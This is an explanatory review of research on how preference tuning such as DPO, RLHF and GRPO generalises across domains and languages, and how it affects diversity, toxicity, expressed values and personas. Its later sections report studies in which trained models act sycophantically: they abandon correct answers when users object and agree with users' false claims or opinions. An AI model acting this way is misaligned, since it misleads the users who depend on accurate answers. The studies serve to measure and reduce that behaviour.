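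The reward model seems to have carried over well from Reddit to news. It ranked 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs correctly, and annotators also agree with one another less often about news summaries. In a small check with human judges, RLHF had no advantage over SFT. On 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. That sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it shows how much the result depends on the judge.

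To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They calculated semantic diversity as one minus the average similarity between the responses' embeddings, so a score of zero means that all the responses have the same meaning. In a separate experiment with 6.7-billion-parameter OPT models, responses to the same prompt scored 0.45 after SFT and only 0.06 after RLHF. Responses to different prompts remained varied, scoring 0.73 with both methods.

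### Six methods on a new kind of summary

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared SFT with five preference methods: DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and tested three transfers:

- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles
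- from engineering questions to cooking questions
- from prompts about cybercrime to prompts about violence and physical harm.

The table shows win rates for Llama models trained only on Reddit data. For summaries and questions, GPT-5-nano compared each response with one written by a person.

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
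| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The last column is the generalisation gap, the score in the training domain minus the score in the new one. DPO's gap is larger than GRPO's because it scored 27 points higher on Reddit posts. On news, their scores differed by only 0.7 points. Karouzos and colleagues nonetheless cite DPO's large gap and GRPO's small one as evidence that offline methods are "highly brittle" under domain shift.

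### What a generalisation gap measures

A gap between the Reddit and news win rates partly reflects how hard the two domains are, since Llama's gap was already 29 points before any training. The judge also compares Reddit summaries with one set of human-written references and news summaries with another. Subtracting one win rate from the other therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training.

DPO and GRPO improved on the SFT model by about the same amount on news, but only DPO also improved much on Reddit posts, the domain it trained on. DPO added 30.3 points on Reddit posts and 22.0 on news, so nearly three-quarters of its improvement carried over. GRPO added 3.0 points on Reddit posts and 22.7 on news.

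The gap between Reddit and news win rates can also shrink because a model gets worse on Reddit. PPO lowered the Reddit win rate from 59.6% to 44.3%, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to forgetting and to PPO's unstable training. PPO also improved on news, but the 15.3-point drop on Reddit would have narrowed the SFT model's 23.5-point gap even without that improvement.

With OLMo, by contrast, DPO had a smaller gap than PPO and GRPO. After training only on Reddit data, its gap was about 1 point, compared with 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO. The next table shows the results when SFT used both Reddit posts and news but the preference data still came only from Reddit.

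| Model | Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 7.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | DPO | 87.8% | 66.9% | 20.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GRPO | 72.5% | 55.9% | 16.6 |

For both models, DPO had the larger gap and the higher win rate on news. Choosing the method with the smaller gap would have given the worse model in both domains. The gap is most useful for comparing methods that do about equally well in the training domain. Otherwise, the score in the new domain matters more.

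Some evidence supports the claim that offline methods transfer badly. ORPO did no better than SFT on news. Without SFT before DPO, Llama still reached 85.2% on Reddit posts but only 38.3% on news.

The training stages before DPO also mattered. After SFT on news alone, DPO on Reddit preferences gave Llama a win rate of 56.8% on news. Adding SFT on Reddit posts just before DPO raised this to 65.6%. The extra stage brought the reference model closer to the preference data, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, and it helped even outside the domain of that data.

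### Cooking questions and violent prompts

Preference training may not have carried over from engineering to cooking questions, although the gaps between the two domains were small and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that helpfulness depends little on the domain. DPO on engineering questions raised Llama's win rate in that domain from 54.6% to 60.7%, but its win rate on cooking questions stayed at about 61%. The gap moved closer to zero because only the engineering score improved.

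The researchers also noticed that models trained on engineering questions sometimes answered like engineers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one such model explained how escaping fat could cause smoke and start a fire. To check whether the judge had missed this, the researchers told it to look for a professional culinary style as well. The win rate then fell by 3.8 points for the model trained with DPO on engineering questions and rose by 3.5 points for a model trained on a stronger model's cooking answers.

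However, a model trained only on real cooking answers lost 3.5 points under the same instruction. The new judge may therefore have rewarded the stronger model's polished style more than suitability for a cooking forum.

The safety test scored models by the share of their responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. Most methods learned too little from the cybercrime data to show whether safety transfers. Before training, Llama scored 38.4% on cybercrime and 32.9% on violence. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime pairs raised these scores only to 43.9% and 39.5%.

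KTO without an SFT stage was an exception. It raised OLMo from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence, while DPO without an SFT stage reached 55.2% and 58.1%. The researchers suggest that KTO benefited from labels on individual responses, but they made those labels by splitting the same pairs that DPO used. A "safer" label means only that a response was safer than the other one in its pair, so the labels add no information about absolute safety. The difference may come from the loss or its settings.

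### Learning from a stronger model

Pseudo-labelling gave the best results in the new domains. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated three responses to each prompt in the new domain. Each became a chosen response, with the dataset's original response as the rejected one, so nobody had to label any pairs. SFT on the chosen responses alone gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 83.4% on news, the highest in the main comparison. DPO reached 78.5%.

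This may have worked because the teacher writes well or because its responses came from the right domain. To separate these explanations, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts.

| Training data | SFT: Reddit | SFT: news | DPO: Reddit | DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.6% | 36.1% | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's summaries of Reddit posts | 72.4% | 44.2% | 90.5% | 62.9% |
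| Teacher's summaries of news | 95.7% | 83.4% | 95.8% | 78.5% |

For DPO, replacing the original Reddit data with the teacher's Reddit summaries added 4.8 points on news, and switching to the teacher's news summaries added another 15.6. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came from matching the domain.

The Reddit results complicate this conclusion. SFT on news summaries produced much better summaries of Reddit posts than SFT on Reddit summaries (95.7% against 72.4%). Matching the domain can't explain this, and neither can the amount of data, because SFT on a tenth of the news summaries still gave 92.8% on Reddit posts and 83.7% on news. The teacher's news summaries may have been longer or more detailed in a way that the judge favoured in both domains.

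The judge preferred the teacher's summary to the human-written one in 96.5% of a sample of news pairs, so a model that copied the teacher closely would score highly whether or not readers agreed with the judge.

Pseudo-labelling also greatly improved safety. With Llama, every method except PPO scored above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime. OLMo did as well after SFT on the teacher's responses, but adding DPO lowered its scores to 63.1% on violence and 74.5% on cybercrime. KTO and ORPO caused no such drop. The drop with DPO resembles the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement, though nobody tested that explanation here.

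### The loss of variety

Pseudo-labelling made repeated summaries of the same article nearly identical in meaning. The table shows the semantic diversity of the Llama models' news summaries.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on both domains, then Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
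| Teacher's summaries of news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

After pseudo-labelling, the DPO model began its summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology with "The article discusses", then reported what the author argued or recommended. This template appeared in about 10% of the summaries from pseudo-labelled models, close to the teacher's rate, but in 0.2% of human-written ones. The judge compared one summary at a time with a reference, so it couldn't detect that a model kept using the same template.

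The variety of a model's summaries depends on both the training data and the method. Karouzos and colleagues say that online reinforcement learning preserves variety. It did so with the teacher's data, but PPO produced the least varied summaries of any method after training only on Reddit data.

A second study of variety, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), supports this. It measured the released versions of Olmo 3 7B after each stage of training. The Think version learned to reason step by step from the outputs of two teacher models, while the Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

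| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more variety from Olmo 3 Instruct than from Olmo 3 Think, which had little left by then. Versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model kept 93% of its variety on average. The results show when variety was lost more clearly than what caused the loss, because the researchers had no control over how Olmo 3 was trained, and Instruct and Think differ in both their SFT data and their preference data.

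Losing variety isn't always harmful, since a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Among correct responses alone, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of their semantic diversity, yet a judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. This benefits a reader who wants one story but may not help someone who wants ten different ideas.

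*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can be less varied or more varied than the text it is meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring the variety closer to the target, increasing or reducing it as needed.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains that the objective used in preference training tends to narrow a model's output. In the earlier example where A won 60% of comparisons, the best policy wrote A 98% of the time with β at 0.1, but would write it 60% of the time with β at 1. The objective exaggerates even trivial preferences, such as a slight liking for one of two synonyms.

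When Kirk and colleagues tried four KL penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties reduced the variety of responses to each prompt and generally lowered win rates. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, but the theory describes the best possible policy, which PPO may not have reached. Developers therefore can't rely on the penalty alone to protect variety.

### Other languages

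Preference data are scarce in most languages, so developers would benefit if English preferences were enough. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested this with a reward model trained only on English preferences but built on a multilingual language model. EuroLLM-9B generated 64 responses to each prompt in seven European languages. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one.

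They then tested the model on Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which this training had not included. The table shows the model's average score on tests such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, and how that score changed after each kind of training.

| Language | Before | SFT on translated responses | SFT on its own best responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 54.3 | −5.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
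| Portuguese | 47.4 | −8.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Swedish | 52.8 | −5.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

DPO avoided the damage that SFT on translations caused, but its gains were very small. Most of the difference between the two seems to come from the training responses rather than the loss function, because SFT on the model's own best responses did almost as well as DPO. SFT also used a learning rate 40 times as high as DPO's, which could explain some of the forgetting.

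On open-ended requests in the seven training languages, the DPO-trained model won 54% to 58% of comparisons with the original model, according to the more reliable of two judges. Training on other models' responses reduced the benefit, which is consistent with the earlier evidence favouring fresh samples. But online training did no better than offline training, although it did in most of the earlier comparisons.

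The reward model ranked 88.2% of pairs correctly across 23 languages. Transfer looks weaker on harder data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English preferences from three Reddit forums and tested them on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. Accuracy averaged 62% (range 57% to 68%), compared with 56% for the language model before this training.

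An English model's implicit reward can also label responses in other languages. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, scored multilingual responses to English instructions this way and used the resulting pairs for further DPO. They report that preferences transferred effectively and that the method needed much less multilingual preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting model scored below EuroLLM-9B in most of the languages they compared. But the two models had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't test the labelling method.

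A more specific behaviour learned through reinforcement learning can also transfer across languages. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) trained models to choose a response language that suited bilingual users of Korean and English. Without further training, the share of suitable responses for users of Korean and Chinese rose by 18.7 points to 73.8% with EXAONE and by 24.1 points to 72.9% with Qwen. The reward depended on users' proficiency in each language, so the models had a clear rule to learn.

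*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models separately in eleven languages and found that much of the improvement from training in one language carried over to the others. English was often not the best language to train in. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages and more from their own data, so strong transfer between widely used languages may not extend to languages with less text.

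### New formats and levels of difficulty

Like Kirk and colleagues, *Metis-SPECS* (2025) found that preference training generalised better than imitation when the task changed. The study used a model that processes images as well as text. With equal amounts of data, SFT learned the required answer format faster, but DPO did better when the test required a different format. DPO with an added SFT loss generalised best.

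Even within one subject, models can generalise poorly to questions of a different difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions into ten difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on one level at a time. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest questions did well at nearby levels, but their performance dropped quickly and was poor from the middle level upwards. On another benchmark, BBH, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. The study concerns training in general rather than preference methods, but it may help explain why Li found so little difference between methods on problems harder than the training data.

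## Do safety behaviours and values learned from preferences carry over?

Preference training can change a model's behaviour in settings the training data never covered. DPO on English text has made models less toxic in many other languages. DPO has also made a model give in to users more often, although the training pairs contained no clear examples of doing so. How far a trait spreads depends largely on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses and on the tendencies the model already had.

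### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Experiments on toxic language give clearer results than the earlier test of transfer from cybercrime to violence. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train six multilingual models on 24,576 English prompts. Each prompt had a non-toxic continuation as the chosen response and a toxic one as the rejected response.

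They then tested the models in 17 languages on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
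| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The two smallest models improved most, probably because the researchers trained all of their parameters, compared with less than 2% in the larger models. Training also made the text less fluent, and the larger models' wording became less varied.

In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. To find out why, Li and colleagues measured how well the model's hidden embeddings could match a sentence to its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches (a correlation of 0.73), so transfer seems to depend on how similarly a model represents the two languages. Earlier studies had found little transfer across languages when models learned to refuse malicious instructions, so the transfer of reduced toxicity doesn't guarantee that other safety behaviours will carry over.

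### What changes inside the model

A language model's layers contain many thousands of neurons. Each neuron has an activation, which depends on the text so far. It also has a value vector, a list of numbers fixed by training. The neuron multiplies the two and adds the result to the hidden embedding, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Some neurons, when active, make insults or obscenities more likely.

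Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, proposed that DPO leaves the neurons that promote toxic text in place but changes earlier parts of the network so that these neurons become less active. The model would therefore keep the ability to write toxic text but bypass it.

Li and colleagues used this account to explain transfer between languages. They found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons pointed towards toxicity and were active on toxic prompts. Some of these neurons promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. After DPO on English data, the 36 neurons became less active in every language tested. Lowering their activations directly, without DPO, cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

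Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the earlier account that toxic neurons explain DPO's effect. In four models that had not yet been trained with DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If the account were complete, this should have reproduced most of the fall in toxicity. Changing the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity reproduced 24% of the fall in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

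DPO had instead made small changes to activations throughout the network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points towards toxicity. Activations can be negative, so there are four ways to reduce the total:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative |
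| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero |

The earlier account covers only the first row. When the researchers changed the activations of the neurons in all four groups, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. This is partly to be expected, because the four groups together include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, about half of the network's neurons. The small effect of the toxic neurons alone is stronger evidence against the earlier account.

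The two sets of experiments are compatible. Li and colleagues showed that 36 neurons can drive toxicity in many languages, but they chose how much to lower the activations rather than matching the reduction DPO had produced. Transfer between languages may instead come from many small changes along a direction that the languages share, though neither study tested this.

Both accounts imply that a model can still produce toxic text after DPO. The value vectors hardly change, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked". The two studies of toxic neurons didn't compare DPO with classic RLHF, so they don't show that DPO preserves more of the original behaviour than RLHF does.

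### When a model's expressed values are set

Models also take positions on contested questions, such as whether a country should restrict immigration. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these positions during the training of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics. For each answer, GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that it supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

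SFT changed these probabilities quickly. When the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These changes matched the data, as 72% of the relevant responses in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were designed mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

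The researchers then trained the models on ordinary preference data. The table shows how much the probability of support changed, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues' conclusion that preference training causes minimal to no drift understates some of these changes. SimPO's 27-point shift on climate change is not far below the 38-point shift from SFT on immigration. DPO also changed more than the table suggests, since it made neutral answers 10 to 13 points less likely and moved some of that probability to opposition. Still, the changes were mostly smaller than those from SFT on WildChat. The researchers attribute this to the preference data, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually took similar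 positions and differed mainly in style.

To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supportive responses as chosen, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, and PPO again had almost no effect.

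DPO may have an uneven effect because the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose a model supports a position 80% of the time and opposes it 20% of the time, and training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by four. Training the model to prefer support raises its rate of support to 94%, but training it to prefer opposition only makes the two stances equally likely. An SFT model's existing leaning would limit classic RLHF in the same way.

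The lack of movement under PPO is harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But DPO comes from an objective with the same penalty, so the difference between the two methods probably depends on the settings. The reward model was trained only on comparisons between support and opposition, so it may have scored unreliably the neutral answers that many of the policies produced. For DPO, the researchers report that a larger β allowed more drift, the opposite of what the formula predicts. This could be due to the slow training at very small β that Kruzhilov found.

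The synthetic pairs and the test questions covered the same 11 topics, so the results show that a stance can carry over to new questions about a topic. They don't show whether training on immigration changes the stance a model expresses on the climate. The labels also favoured one stance throughout, whereas real annotators often disagree about values.

### Training a character with DPO

Some developers use preference training to shape a model's whole manner. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to take on 11 personas, such as humorous, poetic, loving and sycophantic. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing how the assistant behaves. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with these statements as its instructions, and the model in training answered the same prompts without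 them. For each prompt, GLM's answer became the chosen response and the other model's answer became the rejected one.

The researchers first trained the model with DPO on these pairs, adding a small SFT term. The model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on this text.

To measure the change, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A judge then guessed the trait from the model's answer to an unrelated request. Across 25,000 such choices among about 150 traits, the trained models chose the intended traits more often and opposing ones less often, even though the written statements described only desired behaviour. DPO may explain part of this, since it directly lowers the probability of the rejected responses, which were in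 the ordinary assistant's manner. After training on the loving persona, the three models also ranked the traits much more similarly, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

The researchers then tested how well the models kept their personas when instructed to stop any role-play and answer naturally. They trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas a response reflected. On average, models with both stages of training stayed in character more reliably than models that had only DPO, and both did better than models given the persona as an instruction.

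In a second test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model had to continue after the user asked for more. The original model's answer could make the trained model behave more like the original. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, where 1 means it identified every persona correctly.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
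| DPO, then fine-tuning on the model's own reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone was enough to carry a persona to new prompts and usually to keep it in a conversation that had begun differently, but it left clear room for improvement. The second stage added both a new kind of data and more training, and the researchers had no control to separate their effects. They also used GLM 4.5 Air to teach the personas and to judge the trait test. They suggest replacing DPO with reinforcement learning in a future experiment, so it isn't yet known which would produce the more stable character.

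### How preferences can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a false claim. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so a model can learn this trait from preference data without anyone intending it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with it. If each agreeing response has a reward higher by g than each correcting one, the formula for the best policy gives the share after training:

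p × exp(g/β) / ( p × exp(g/β) + 1 − p )

If 20% of responses agree at first and g is 1, training raises that share to 40% when β is 1, 65% when β is 0.5 and almost 100% when β is 0.1. Real rewards vary within each group, so Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing responses with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if correcting responses score higher on average.

They add that a model confident enough in its own knowledge is protected, because it almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with. This protection is weak when β is small. With β at 0.1, a model that initially agreed 0.1% of the time would end up agreeing 96% of the time.

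Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They calculate the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising, and prove that the resulting policy is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one RLHF would otherwise reach. Their analysis concerns the best policy for a given reward, so it also applies to DPO when DPO and RLHF are equivalent.

### Which stage makes models sycophantic?

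The theory shows that preference training can increase sycophancy, but not that it is the main source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured three forms of sycophancy after each training stage of three open models: dropping a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. SmolLM3's preference stage used a variant of DPO, and the other two models used DPO itself. Each cell shows the rate after SFT and then after the preference stage.

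| Form of sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting self-image | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Sycophancy was already high after SFT, and the preference stage raised it in only four of the nine cases. Human preferences may still have contributed, because much of the SFT data was written by other models that had themselves been through preference training.

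Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the training stage at which sycophancy appears depends on its form. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. When the prompt contained a wrong claim, even models with only pretraining shifted towards it, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, pretrained models mostly kept it, while every model with later training gave up correct answers more often. DPO reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

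A model that rarely changes its answers may still be influenced by users' claims. Later training made models favour their first answers much more strongly, so a user's claim changed fewer answers even when it had the same influence.

Sycophancy and related weaknesses, such as copying the error in a wrongly labelled example, may generalise separately. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even when two of these weaknesses looked alike in a model's behaviour, they occupied different directions in its hidden embeddings. Training that reduces one may therefore leave others in place.

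### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of spread in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that all the models answered correctly, then challenged the answers with 11 objections. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

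This has no obvious source in the DPO data. Only 4% of the pairs involved more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. In pairs where exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

The researchers traced the change to the models that wrote the responses. For about half the pairs, OLMo 3's developers had used Geng and colleagues' delta learning recipe, with Qwen3-32B writing every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. On the same test, the larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

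This fits the formula Pan and colleagues derived, in which DPO favours whatever the chosen source writes more often than the rejected source does. The same contrast that lets a model learn from weak responses can therefore pass on an unwanted trait. However, the more sycophantic teacher was often also larger and more capable, so the correlation doesn't fully separate sycophancy from other differences between large and small models.

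Filtering the data barely reduced sycophancy, even when Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs, choosing those that seemed to contribute most to it. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the Qwen data were enough to produce the full effect, which suggests that many pairs each contribute a little. They recommend using chosen and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy. In practice, a judge can select responses from a large pool of models. The original Tülu 3 data came from such a pool, and training on them with DPO slightly reduced sycophancy. Replacing the responses with those of the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

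These results seem to conflict with the small rise, from 60.5% to 63.8%, that Yang, Zehr and colleagues found for OLMo 3. The objections in their test became more forceful and eventually cited supposed evidence, which may have made the SFT model change its answer so often that DPO had less room to raise the rate. Both studies found, as did Yao and colleagues, that DPO lowered this form of sycophancy in Tülu 3.

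### Does DPO differ from classic RLHF here?

None of these studies trained DPO and classic RLHF on the same preference pairs and compared the resulting sycophancy. Blank and colleagues came closest, comparing DPO with related losses and with SFT. Six related losses, including KTO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO did. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses therefore matters more than the exact loss. A separate reward model would learn from the same contrast, but nobody has tested whether it would pick up such a faint signal.

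Reinforcement learning can also change sycophancy as a side effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs. Sycophancy rose above a neutral baseline in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a particular value and fell below it in all 20 that suppressed one. The individual changes were small, and in 38 runs the margin of error overlapped with the baseline's. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during the final stage of reinforcement learning, after DPO had added only 2.2. That stage used tasks with checkable answers instead of human preferences, so it isn't a test of classic RLHF.

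A direct test would train copies of one SFT model with each method on the same pairs, then compare the resulting models at similar distances from the original. It would also need a control like the one in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), where researchers trained some models with DPO on randomly shuffled labels. Any change in those models must come from the training process itself rather than from the preferences.
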